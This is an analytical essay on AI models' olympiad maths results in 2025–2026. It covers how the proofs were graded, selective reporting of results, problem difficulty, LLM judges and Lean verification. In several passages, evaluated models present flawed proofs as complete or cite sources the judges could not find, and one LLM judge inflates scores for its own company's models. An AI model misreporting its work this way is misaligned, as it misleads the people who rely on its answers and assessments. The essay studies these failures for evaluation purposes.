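Dolinar's two statements are consistent because they concern different things. On 19 July Dolinar said that the IMO could not vouch for how the companies got their answers, and two days later confirmed that one company's answers were right. Google DeepMind makes the same distinction at the end of its announcement, saying that the IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct but did not review the system, the process or the model.

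OpenAI had no such confirmation. Myers did not think that any of the 91 coordinators had assessed its scripts. Alexander Wei, who led the project, says that OpenAI hired former IMO medallists from outside the company as graders, that three of them read each proof, and that all three agreed every time. Wei also checked the proofs, and Brown admits to being unable to follow them. Former medallists can recognise a correct olympiad proof, but OpenAI chose and paid these graders, and they didn't have the official marking schemes.

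The missing marking scheme hardly matters for a complete and correct proof, which would get 7 points under any scheme, but it matters if a proof has a gap. The first five problems were unusually accessible in 2025, and 45 students finished on exactly 35 points, the boundary for gold. Neither company had any points from Problem 6, so if a strict marker had taken one point off any of its five proofs, it would have earned silver instead of gold. vEnhance, who helped to mark Problem 3, recalls that the official scheme for it was strict.

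This was a practical question because the proofs by OpenAI's model are terse and oddly phrased. Wei calls the style "a little atrocious". The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs but posted the originals for transparency. One participant in the Lean discussions could not understand them and thought the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. Alex Meiburg had seen people say they would take points off a student who wrote this way, but Meiburg preferred it to the smooth phrases that often hide a missing step in models' proofs.

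The best reply to these objections is that both companies published their proofs. A reader who doubts the graders can check the mathematics, which is rarely possible with a company's benchmark score. One reader who worked through both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 thought they would most likely all get full marks, although OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 went a long time without making progress. The same reader had not checked the answers to Problem 2, which was geometry, or Problem 3, the hardest of the five judging by its position in the contest. Chen, the coordinator who blogs as vEnhance, congratulated the researchers and advised readers to study the problems and solutions, calling medal comparisons "more distracting than helpful".

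Both systems' proofs were therefore very likely essentially correct. OpenAI's score of 35 is a little less certain than Google DeepMind's, because no IMO marker is known to have confirmed it. The doubt is over a point or two, which could change the colour of a medal but would make very little difference to an estimate of the model's ability.

### How the models produced them

A correct proof does not show who or what found it. If OpenAI's staff had suggested the key idea for Problem 3, the published text would look the same. On this point, Dolinar's warning applies to every company, including those that worked with the IMO.

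Tao explained the difficulty on the social network Mastodon by imagining changes to the rules for students. A team leader might give them several days for each question, or rewrite the questions in a more convenient form. The students might have textbooks, proof software and the internet. All six might work together, with the leader steering them away from unpromising approaches, and then submit only their best solutions. A team that could not always reach bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold with some of these changes. Tao therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, and declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods the company had not disclosed before the contest. Tao added that the remarks were not about any single result.

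By the companies' own accounts, some of these changes did not apply in July 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said they used the official wording, kept to the hours of the exam and gave their models no tools. A reader in *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025) concluded that Google's model had used one 4.5-hour session for the whole contest, while OpenAI's had used two, but the phrase "within the 4.5-hour competition time limit" could also mean 4.5 hours for each of two sessions.

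Other changes on Tao's list did apply, at least in part. Both systems followed many lines of reasoning at once, a little like a team working on one problem, so they could do a vast amount of computation in nine hours. Brown told Reuters that OpenAI's run was "very expensive" but would not give a figure. In the interview, he mentions a "multi-agent" component, meaning several copies of a model working together, but declines to describe it. Google DeepMind gave its model general advice on how to approach IMO problems but did not publish the wording in its announcement. The wording matters because a hint fitted to one of the six problems would help unfairly, unlike harmless advice such as "try small cases first."

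The companies also described their preparation differently. OpenAI stressed that its model was not built for the IMO, while Google DeepMind said it had trained its model further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data and given it access to worked solutions. The difference is probably smaller than it sounds, because Brown later said that OpenAI had also collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data, though its model could not look anything up during the exam. Andy Jiang, who started two of the discussions, observed that a general training method can still produce a specialised system. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned by a general method but could only play Go. Jiang was willing to believe OpenAI's claim if the company published a paper on its methods.

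Undisclosed human help would make the claim false, since the score would no longer be the model's, but no evidence of such help has emerged. Wei watched the model's partial progress during the run, but the only involvement the team describes is watching and keeping the computers stable. Heavy computing would leave the score true but would affect the cost of achieving it and how it compares with the score of a student working alone. Defenders reply that a machine's ability to think in parallel is a real ability, which its users will have too, and that most teenagers would still score zero with nearly every advantage on Tao's list. That seems a good answer to anyone who thinks the result was trivial, but it doesn't show whether one company's model was better than the other's.

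Buzzard's preferred remedy is to make results reproducible. The IMO Grand Challenge, which Buzzard helped to promote, called for an AI that could win gold using Lean and open-source methods. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems did not meet those terms. A participant in Thaman's discussion proposed relaxing them because the IMO had now verified a result in ordinary language, but Thaman objected that one can't waive agreed criteria after the event. Buzzard confirmed that the challenge was always intended to require both Lean and open methods. Outsiders also could not rerun either model. OpenAI did not plan to release anything with the same mathematical ability for several months, and Google DeepMind offered access first to a group of trusted testers.

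### Results that nobody announced

In the last of Tao's imagined changes, the leader withdraws the team if none of the students has a satisfactory solution, and nobody ever learns that it took part. A company testing a model in its own offices can do this, but a human team at the IMO can't, because the organisers know who is in the room.

Even before the contest, AI developers had a clear incentive to publicize only strong results. In the June discussion, the mathematician Patrick Massot relayed that the team behind AlphaProof, one of Google DeepMind's 2024 systems, said it wasn't interested in competing again because a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. Massot added that this might be a bluff. On 17 July, after both exam papers were finished, Jason Rute knew of only one group, Numina, that had said publicly it would compete. The companies that later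 reported strong scores had not publicly promised to report weak ones.

About two months before the exam, Brown offered to bet a colleague that OpenAI's model would win gold, and the colleague thought the chance was below one in three. If the model had missed gold, quite possibly no one outside the company would have heard about the attempt.

Suppose ten companies each have a 20% chance of a gold-medal score, and only those that get one announce their results. The chance of at least one announcement is 89%, and the average number of announcements is two. A reader who sees only the announcements would conclude that leading models reliably win gold, even though four out of five attempts fail. These numbers are invented, and no one outside the AI companies knows how many private attempts there were in 2025.

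Selective reporting hides how often such systems succeed, so readers cannot tell how surprised to be if the same model failed on next year's paper. The published scores are still true, since OpenAI's five proofs would be just as correct if twenty other laboratories had failed and not reported it. Neither company hid the problem it failed on. OpenAI said that its model had returned "no answer" to Problem 6, and Brown confirmed that this scored zero.

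A list of entrants, fixed before the exam, would solve most of this with little effort. *IMO 2025*, written by a marker, goes further and calls for someone outside the companies to set the conditions and publish them. MathArena's test in the days after the 2025 exam came closest to this, since its team chose the models and published every score. But it could test only publicly available models, which included none of the gold-medal systems.

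## The case that a genuine contest result can say little

Suppose the companies were right in July 2025 that the problems were new, nobody helped the models, and all five proofs deserved full marks, whoever graded them. The result could still be uninformative. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), published less than three weeks after the announcements, attributes this to bad luck with the exam problems. The five that the models solved were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any that a system had solved.

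### A paper with a gap in the middle

The argument relies on the *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* by the olympiad coach Evan Chen (2025). It rates problems in steps of 5, from 5 for the easiest that belongs at an IMO to 50 for the hardest that a timed exam can reasonably include. The 2025 ratings follow, with Epoch AI's view of what each problem required.

| Problem | Field | MOHS rating | What it required |
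|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Doing the obvious thing |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Working through a fair number of cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Doing the obvious thing |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof |

A problem rated 25 is of medium difficulty, and students from the strongest countries might just conceivably struggle with it. At 40, no country should expect full marks from its whole team. Only a handful of students solve a 45, and Chen calls a 50 "brutal". By Chen's ratings, the 2025 paper had nothing from 30 to 45, while every IMO from 2000 to 2024 had at least one problem in that range, except in 2001, when nothing was above 25. Only the 2007 and 2020 papers had a 50.

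A system that solves every problem up to difficulty 25 and fails at 50 could have its limit anywhere between the two, and most of the interesting possibilities for AI in mid-2025 were in that range.

### What AI systems had already solved

AlphaProof held the record. Google DeepMind used it on the 2024 problems together with a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains the method. AlphaProof combines a language model with a search through proof steps in Lean. Each proof that passes Lean's check becomes training material for the model. AlphaProof practised this way on millions of problems. During the contest, it generated variations of the contest problems and trained on those until it found a full solution.

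AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, which Chen rates 5, 25 and 40. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, rated 10, within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems, rated 35 and 45. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points.

Only five students had solved Problem 6, but AlphaProof's proof of it disappointed some readers. The problem asks for a proof that any function with one property also has another. People usually prove general facts about such functions and build on them. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly, producing a long, tedious analysis of cases. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' marking guide resembled it. Gowers was more impressed, and said that finding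 such a "non-obvious construction" was well beyond what he had thought possible.

AlphaProof could only write formal proofs, so a general language model matching its result on a problem rated 40 would have been news. The 2025 paper couldn't show whether a general model could do this, because none of its problems was rated near 40.

Language models had also made progress before July. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think, an earlier version of the system that later reached the gold standard, had solved a problem rated 30 from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest with the same format as the IMO. That problem was harder than any IMO problem a model solved two months later. Even a model the public could use, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the 2025 IMO problem rated 25 in one of its four attempts in MathArena's test, and came fairly close on the two rated 15. But for each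 attempt, the model wrote 32 solutions and compared them in pairs until one was left, so the four attempts took 128 solutions.

### The easiest problem and the hardest

Epoch AI also read the proofs for signs of a new kind of reasoning. It found the most interesting example in Problem 1, the easiest problem for people. In this problem, n lines together pass through every point of a triangular grid with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

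The insight is that when n is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle's edge contains 3n − 3 points, and a line that doesn't run along a side can cover at most two of them. So n such lines would cover at most 2n points, which is too few when n is greater than 3. Removing the line along the side leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape, with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces any larger case to n = 3, where a student can check by hand that the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3.

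Chen's solution covers the step from one triangle to the next in one sentence, because a reader can picture it. OpenAI's and Google's models both proved the same step with paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects that the models can't use anything like spatial intuition and just needed more thinking time to work around that.

Problem 6 had no algebraic workaround. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 4,048 tiles. The minimum is 2,112, and a solver has to find an arrangement that achieves it and prove that none uses fewer. Six of the 630 students did both. No language model seems to have found even the number. Epoch AI would have learned more from a somewhat easier problem of the same kind.

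Problem 1 also shows a weakness in Epoch AI's argument. It was rated 5, yet none of the public models that MathArena tested solved it, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25. Chen rates difficulty for well-trained students, and calls the ratings personal opinions that nobody should take too seriously. If a problem rated 5 is harder for machines than one rated 25, then "no harder than problems AI could already solve" is true on the human scale but may be false for machines, and solving Problem 1 was progress that the ratings could not measure.

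### How little six problems can reveal

An illustrative calculation shows how much the choice of problems matters. Suppose a system's ability is a single number on Chen's scale, and its chance of solving a problem is 1/(1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)/5)). It would then solve half of the problems rated at its own level and 88% of those rated 10 lower. The table compares systems with abilities of 30 and 45 on the 2025 paper and on an invented paper with two easy, two medium and two hard problems.

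| Problem | Rating | Chance at ability 30 | Chance at ability 45 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Problem 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.006 |
| 2025, Problem 2 | 20 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.113 |
| 2025, Problem 3 | 25 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 0.251 |
| 2025, Problem 4 | 15 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.045 |
| 2025, Problem 5 | 15 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.045 |
| 2025, Problem 6 | 50 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.251 |
| Expected solves, 2025 paper | | 4.53 | 5.24 | 0.71 |
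| Invented paper, each of two | 10 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.017 |
| Invented paper, each of two | 25 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 0.251 |
| Invented paper, each of two | 40 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Expected solves, invented paper | | 3.66 | 5.42 | 1.76 |

The same improvement raises the expected number of problems solved by about 0.7 on the 2025 paper and about 1.8 on the invented one. Most of the difference comes from the two problems rated 40, which a system of ability 45 usually solves and one of ability 30 usually doesn't.

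The result in 2025 was five solves and a failure on Problem 6. Under this formula, the weaker system would get that result 57% of the time and the stronger one 71% of the time. An observer who began with even odds between the two would end up only 55% confident that the system was the stronger one. On the invented paper, solving everything except one of the two hardest problems would raise that confidence from 50% to 78%. Real systems don't have a single ability, as Problem 1 showed, but the formula helps explain why a paper with no problems of middling difficulty is a poor test of abilities in that range.

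Even an IMO paper becomes saturated at the top of the ability scale. Raising ability from 65 to 80 adds less than 0.05 expected solves on the 2025 paper, because a system at either level solves nearly everything. This became a practical problem a year later, when a model scored 42 out of 42 for the first time, as the journalist Richard Chen reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

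### Where the gold boundary comes from

Reporting a medal instead of a score loses more information, because the score needed for gold depends on how that year's students did. The IMO's *Results* page lists gold boundaries of 24 points in 2021, 34 in 2022, 32 in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Google DeepMind's score of 28 in 2024 was one point short of gold, but it would have been four points above the 2021 boundary. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for AI, partly because people and machines find different problems hard.

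*Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) describes a procedure introduced in 2015 in which the Jury voted on charts of how many medals of each colour there would be, without seeing the corresponding scores. The Jury therefore does not choose the medal boundary by asking what score shows outstanding mathematics.

In 2025 there were 321 medals, so the usual 1:2:3 ratio would have given about 53 golds. But the Jury had to treat all 45 students on 35 points alike, so it could award either 72 golds or fewer than 30. It chose 72. If it had chosen the smaller number, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also scored 35, would have had silver-level results for the same proofs, and probably much less prominent press coverage.

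Students' scores also depend on circumstances that don't affect a machine in the same way. In 2017, students averaged 2.304 points out of 7 on Problem 2 and only 0.042 on Problem 3, though Evan Chen gives both the same difficulty rating, 40. Chen thinks that Problem 2 used up the time students needed for Problem 3, and that an overly generous marking scheme inflated scores on Problem 2. A system that can work on all three of the day's problems at once wouldn't run short of time in this way.

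### What the result did show

Epoch AI grants that the 2025 result was a real achievement in reliability. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, and all five of its solutions were complete, with no logical gaps. This is hard to do by luck, since a system that solves each problem 70% of the time would solve all five on one try only 17% of the time, compared with 77% for a system that solves each problem 95% of the time. Models from two companies did it on the same problems. They also wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check, so they needed a good sense of what makes a proof valid. Epoch AI notes that this could matter in other fields where experts can recognise good work but software can't verify it.

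That seems a bigger concession than Epoch AI's title suggests. Earlier models lost marks on medium problems through small logical errors, and a nearly correct proof may have little value for someone who wants to use it.

Other observers thought the jump in scores was important in itself. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2025) are sceptical about much of the excitement but conclude that there had been "significant progress". They compare the companies' 35 points with MathArena's results for public models, where Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 and no other model averaged more than 7. Epoch AI replies that much of the ability was already there, and mentions a claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the same five problems without further training, using only a scaffold (a program that runs the model repeatedly and has it check its work).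 But Davis and Marcus note that the researchers had to give the model problem-specific hints in two cases, which makes the claim much weaker evidence.

The result also surprised forecasters. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a commentary on the announcements, says prediction markets had not predicted it and argues that people should update their views. Epoch AI had put the chance that a language model would solve at least three problems at 60%. It gave only a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, where the hardest problems usually appear. Models then solved Problem 3. Epoch AI can fairly answer that this Problem 3 had a difficulty rating of only 25, and that its preview had warned that the colour of a medal would not settle the question. Still, models solved five problems, more than Epoch AI expected, so the result should have changed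 its estimate of how quickly they were becoming reliable, even if it showed no new kind of reasoning.

Combining contests is the obvious remedy for a small sample. If a system solves half of all problems of some kind, its score on six of them has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. On the 162 problems that Balunovic and colleagues pooled, the standard error is about 4 points. Pooling also makes a gap in one contest's paper less important, because another contest may fill it.

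Epoch AI tried this later in 2025 by placing problems from the AIME, USAMO and IMO on a common difficulty scale. The results were clear at the lower levels, where public models solved more than 95% of the problems. The second-highest level (MOHS ratings of 20 to 35) had only four problems. The highest (40 to 50) had two, and no language model was known to have solved either.

To add to these, Epoch AI gave the public version of Deep Think two problems from the 2024 IMO, including the one rated 40 that AlphaProof had solved. Deep Think failed all ten attempts at each. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving a problem would fail ten times in a row only about 6% of the time, so this is fairly strong evidence about those two problems. The solutions had been public for a year, which, if anything, should have made the test easier. But the public version was weaker than the one that reached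 the gold standard, scoring 61% on the 2025 IMO problems against 83%, and even with the extra problem, the highest level had only three problems.

More contests would add problems at that level slowly. Chen rated 33 of the IMO problems from 2000 to 2024 at 40 or above, about four every three years.

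## Grading proofs without the official markers

More olympiads would give testers more hard problems, but the answers are proofs that somebody has to mark. Testers without the IMO's coordinators or marking schemes hire people who know olympiad mathematics, use other language models as judges, or have the system write its proof in Lean for a computer to check. An outsider can now usually tell a complete proof from a hopeless one, but deciding how many points a flawed proof deserves is much harder.

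### Human experts

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release. Each model wrote four full solutions to each of the six problems, and the team converted the solutions to PDFs without the models' names. The four judges had all been in their national IMO teams or reached the last stage of selection. They practised on three problems from the year before, and then two of them independently marked each problem out of 7.

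The USAMO doesn't publish its marking schemes, so the team wrote its own, using solutions from an online forum. Problem 1, for example, asks for a proof that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d if n is odd and large enough. The scheme gave one point for writing each digit as a formula, three for rearranging the formula into a form that is easy to bound, and two for showing that the digit in position i is at least n/2ⁱ, rounded down. The last point was for saying how large n has to be, and solvers lost it if they hadn't proved that nᵏ has at most k digits. That fact follows easily from nᵏ being less than (2n)ᵏ, but the argument needs it because the bound shrinks as i grows. Another group of experts might reasonably have ignored the omission or taken off two points.

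The best of the eleven models, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged only 12.6 points out of 42, and seven models averaged 2 points or less. Those seven got full marks on one of their 168 attempts, when Grok 3 solved Problem 1. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had roughly matched the top 1% of students on that year's AIME, averaged 0.9.

The judges recorded the first serious error in each failed solution. Faulty logic was the most common kind. Claude 3.7, for example, proved a claim for one coefficient of a polynomial and then treated it as proved for all of them. Other solutions relied on an unproved assumption, started from an approach that could not work or contained a miscalculation. In all four of its attempts at Problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited sources that the judges could not find. Students usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have succeeded,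 so the judges had to find errors in solutions presented as complete and correct.

All four models that scored above 5% were among five added after the first round of marking, when the judges could no longer work fully blind, so their scores call for some caution. It is also unclear whether any of the four came out before the exam. Petrov and colleagues say that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 10.3 points, was released before it, while Dekoninck and colleagues write that the best model released before the exam scored just under 5%. Neither problem affects the main finding, since even the highest score was only 30%.

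Balunovic and colleagues used similar marking for the 2025 IMO, but for each answer the model wrote 32 solutions and compared them, and the judges saw only the winner. GPT-5, which came out after the exam, scored highest with 16 points (38%), three short of a bronze medal. Its 24 answers cost about $200.

One judge looked briefly at some solutions before selection and roughly estimated that scores would have been below 10% without selection. Such a large effect is plausible. If each solution has a 10% chance of being right, 32 independent tries will include at least one right solution 97% of the time, and the score then depends mostly on whether the model can recognise it. The judge also noticed that some rejected solutions read better than the winners but contained more factual errors, so the models were apparently not just picking the most polished text.

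These results are now out of date. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO, or about 40 points out of 42, and that the later GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. Marking errors could not plausibly explain a rise from 30% to 95%.

Smaller differences are less certain, because experts disagree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and planted errors that should lose a chosen number of points. Two experts marked the 48 altered solutions, giving the same score 58% of the time and scores within one point 85% of the time. The typical difference (the root mean square) was 1.09 points per solution. If disagreements on different problems were independent, two experts would typically differ by about 2.7 points on a six-problem paper, which is enough to change the colour of a medal. Experts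 should agree more closely on complete proofs, which need no deductions.

Two official juries marked AI proofs for MathArena in 2025. The jury at the Miklós Schweitzer competition, a Hungarian contest for university students, didn't know that some of the scripts came from AI. The jury at the Putnam, the main American university contest, knew this but not which model had written each script. It gave 86% to a DeepSeek model running in a scaffold, which would have placed the model among the top three humans. Marking by an official jury is better evidence than marking by an outsider, because the same people applied the same scheme to the students.

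Expert marking is also slow and tiring. Scientific American describes a 2026 test on research problems, for which graders met at Harvard for two days. They accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, and some answers were borderline. One organiser called the work "a painful, thankless task". An advantage of human marking is that sceptical readers can recheck it. The MathArena team publishes the models' solutions and the judges' reasons for each score, so anyone who knows enough mathematics can dispute any marks deducted.

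### Language models as judges

Petrov and colleagues also tried replacing their human judges with language models. They gave each LLM judge the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good marking. The table shows some of the scores, out of 42.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human experts | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
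| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

Two of the judges were unreliable. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its highest score to QwQ, whose proofs the experts thought almost worthless, and gave its own proofs 22 times the experts' score. OpenAI's o4-mini came much closer to the experts, but its scores were too high by an average of 8.5 points for the four OpenAI models in the test and 2.8 points for the other seven. The paper puts this bias at 41.3% more points for OpenAI's models. By contrast, o3-mini gave OpenAI's models slightly lower scores than it gave the others.

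The MathArena team graded proofs from the 2026 USAMO with a jury of three models, followed by human review. Gemini 3.1 Pro first drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions. Most of the drafts needed major changes by hand, some because they ruled out small variations on a valid approach. Gemini then rewrote every proof in a standard format, so that style would matter less. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked each proof separately and could run code to check calculations. If their scores were close, the lowest counted. Otherwise each judge saw all three assessments and marked again, and the lowest of the new scores counted. The team chose the lowest because LLM judges tend to be too generous.

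| Model that wrote the proofs | Jury | After human review | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.4% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The jury's scores for these models are within a percentage point of the final scores. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that automated marking is accurate, but the close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human reviewers could read the judges' explanations while they worked. On the two geometry problems, where many solutions ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every error and mainly checked that similar errors lost the same number of points. They would therefore have missed any error on these problems that all three judges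 missed. GPT-5.4 alone would have given nearly the same results as the jury, so the agreement depended heavily on one good judge.

The table shows little sign of favouritism. Gemini overrated its own proofs by 11 percentage points but Claude's by 19, and all three judges gave GPT-5.4 almost the same score. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, tested for favouritism more carefully. It compared LLM judges' scores with those of human experts, allowing for the quality and difficulty of each proof and each judge's overall strictness. Any preference judges had for their own model family was negligible compared with their general generosity. The large bias that Petrov and colleagues found therefore seems to have been specific to o4-mini, or to judges of that period. A generous judge can still distort a ranking, because it can overrate weak proofs by more than strong ones.

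Ospanov and colleagues offer a harder test, because experts marked their solutions without help from any model. They measure agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Differences are penalised by their square, so being four points out counts 16 times as much as being one point out. The two human experts reached 0.76. None of the models reached 0.70, even when given the marking scheme and a correct solution, and without those aids the best reached only 0.53. Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of one of MathArena's judges, scored 0.45 and gave about 1.4 points too many per solution, which would come to about 8 points on a full paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro overrated Claude's proofs by the same amount in the MathArena test.

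This study probably underestimates the best current judges, since its detailed results are for models weaker than GPT-5.4 and the errors were designed to be subtle. It also found a way to improve the judges it tested. The model writes a case for each possible score from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair those cases are, focusing more on the scores whose cases are rated well. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its overscoring to about 0.3 points.

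Many tests only require judging whether a proof is right, which is an easier task. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap judges with public weights agree with the reference verdicts as often as leading models do, at 1–10% of the cost. When several judges are used, the voting rule affects which errors they make. If all of them must accept a proof, few wrong proofs pass, but some right ones fail. A majority vote lets more right proofs through, but also more wrong ones.

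A reader can read an LLM judge's explanations, and can rerun the judge if the tester publishes the instructions and the model is still available. But models don't stay available for long. When Anthropic used a 2026 benchmark of research reports, it had to replace the original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available. Anthropic notes that changing the judge can move scores on this benchmark by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of the systems stays the same.

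### Claude Opus 5 on the 2026 olympiad

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, describes how Anthropic used LLM judges and a human check to grade the model's solutions to the IMO of 15–16 July 2026. The model's knowledge cutoff was May, so the problems were new to it. It wrote four independent solutions to each problem without tools or a scaffold. A model wrote the marking schemes, and Anthropic checked them against solutions published by others. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Anthropic models then judged each solution, which counted as correct only if all three agreed. All 24 solutions passed.

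For each problem, human experts marked only the first solution in the packet, as Anthropic had specified in advance. Each of these solutions received 7 points, for a total of 42 out of 42.

Critics feared in 2025 that developers would pick the best of several attempts. Choosing the solutions in advance prevents this. Suppose that each solution has an 80% chance of being right. The six solutions named beforehand would then all be right only 26% of the time. If the developer could instead submit the best of the four solutions to each problem, all six would be right 99% of the time. A perfect score is therefore much stronger evidence that the model is reliable when the solutions are named in advance than when they are picked afterwards.

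The human marking was also a small check on the LLM judges. If one of the four solutions to each problem had been wrong, there would still have been an 18% chance that all six solutions the experts saw were correct. The evidence for the score of 42 is therefore stronger than the evidence that all 24 solutions were right.

Anthropic still announced this result itself. It doesn't name the experts or say how many marked each proof. It says they used "the IMO rubric", which may mean only the seven-point scale, since the official schemes are internal. Once, when a solution ran out of space, Anthropic had the model try again with less effort, which is a small advantage over students, who can't start again with a new time limit. Readers could check the proofs that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025, but Anthropic's system card doesn't include the model's proofs. The score of 42 is 13 points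 above the contest's gold boundary, though, so whether the model reached gold doesn't depend on how strictly a marker would treat one or two gaps.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In Lean, a theorem and its proof are both written as computer code, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. But Lean checks only the proof of the theorem as written in the file, so someone has to make sure that this theorem matches the exam problem.

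A small slip in translating a problem into Lean can make it trivial. The 2025 USAMO problem about digits asks for one number N that works for every odd n greater than N. Suppose a translator reverses the order and asks only that each odd n have some N such that the digits are large if n is greater than N. A prover can then choose N equal to n. Since n is never greater than itself, there is nothing left to prove, and Lean will accept a proof of a line or two.

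The output of AxiomProver, a system from the company Axiom Math, lets a reader guard against this. It consists of two files, one containing the formal statement of the problem and the other the proof. In an appendix to *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026), Kenny Lau explains how to paste them into a public checking tool. The tool confirms that the second file proves the statement in the first without changing any of the definitions. The reader then only has to check that the first file matches the original problem, which takes some knowledge of Lean but is far less work than following the proof.

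That comparison is important because AxiomProver often writes the statement as well as the proof. In *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang describe it as taking problems in ordinary or formal language and returning both files. The checking tool can't detect a translation mistake that appears in both files. To address this in its own Lean test, the MathArena team finalizes the statements before any model sees them, and a person with Lean experience compares each one with its source. Myers's call for a common Lean version of the IMO problems did not apply to systems that read and answer in ordinary language and use Lean only internally.

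Problems that require finding a value need more care. Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO is to find all positive integers k for which a certain formula always gives a whole number, and the answer is the even numbers. A Lean theorem has to state some answer before anyone can prove it. If the translator writes "the even numbers", the system no longer has to find the answer. If the translator leaves a blank, the system could fill it with "all k for which the formula always gives a whole number", which is true and easy to prove but only restates the problem. Lean would accept the proof, so a person has to check that the system gave a real answer.

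*Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026) gives an example of an answer blank filled in properly. AxiomProver received a research problem in ordinary language that asked for a formula but didn't include the answer. The system worked out the formula, wrote it into the formal statement and then proved the statement. A reader can see at once that the statement contains an explicit formula.

Axiom Math also entered its system, AxiomProver, in the 2025 Putnam exam. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor sent the company the problems on 6 December 2025, after each half of the exam had begun. AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* contains the Lean files, including a 1,333-line proof for Problem A3 that took 165 minutes. In *AxiomProver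 solves Putnam 2025*, on a forum for Lean users, Zhao (2026) pointed out that the company says it verified the files with SafeVerify, a separate checker. Other people can repeat that check, which makes these solutions easier to trust than a panel's marks.

Petrov and colleagues object to Lean's strictness because a small error can make an otherwise sound proof fail, where a human marker might take off one point. A formal score therefore counts complete solutions and gives little information about partial progress. Writing in Lean is also harder for models than writing in ordinary language, so a system may fail because it couldn't express an argument it had found. Dekoninck and colleagues report that some systems built for Lean cost more than $50 per problem.

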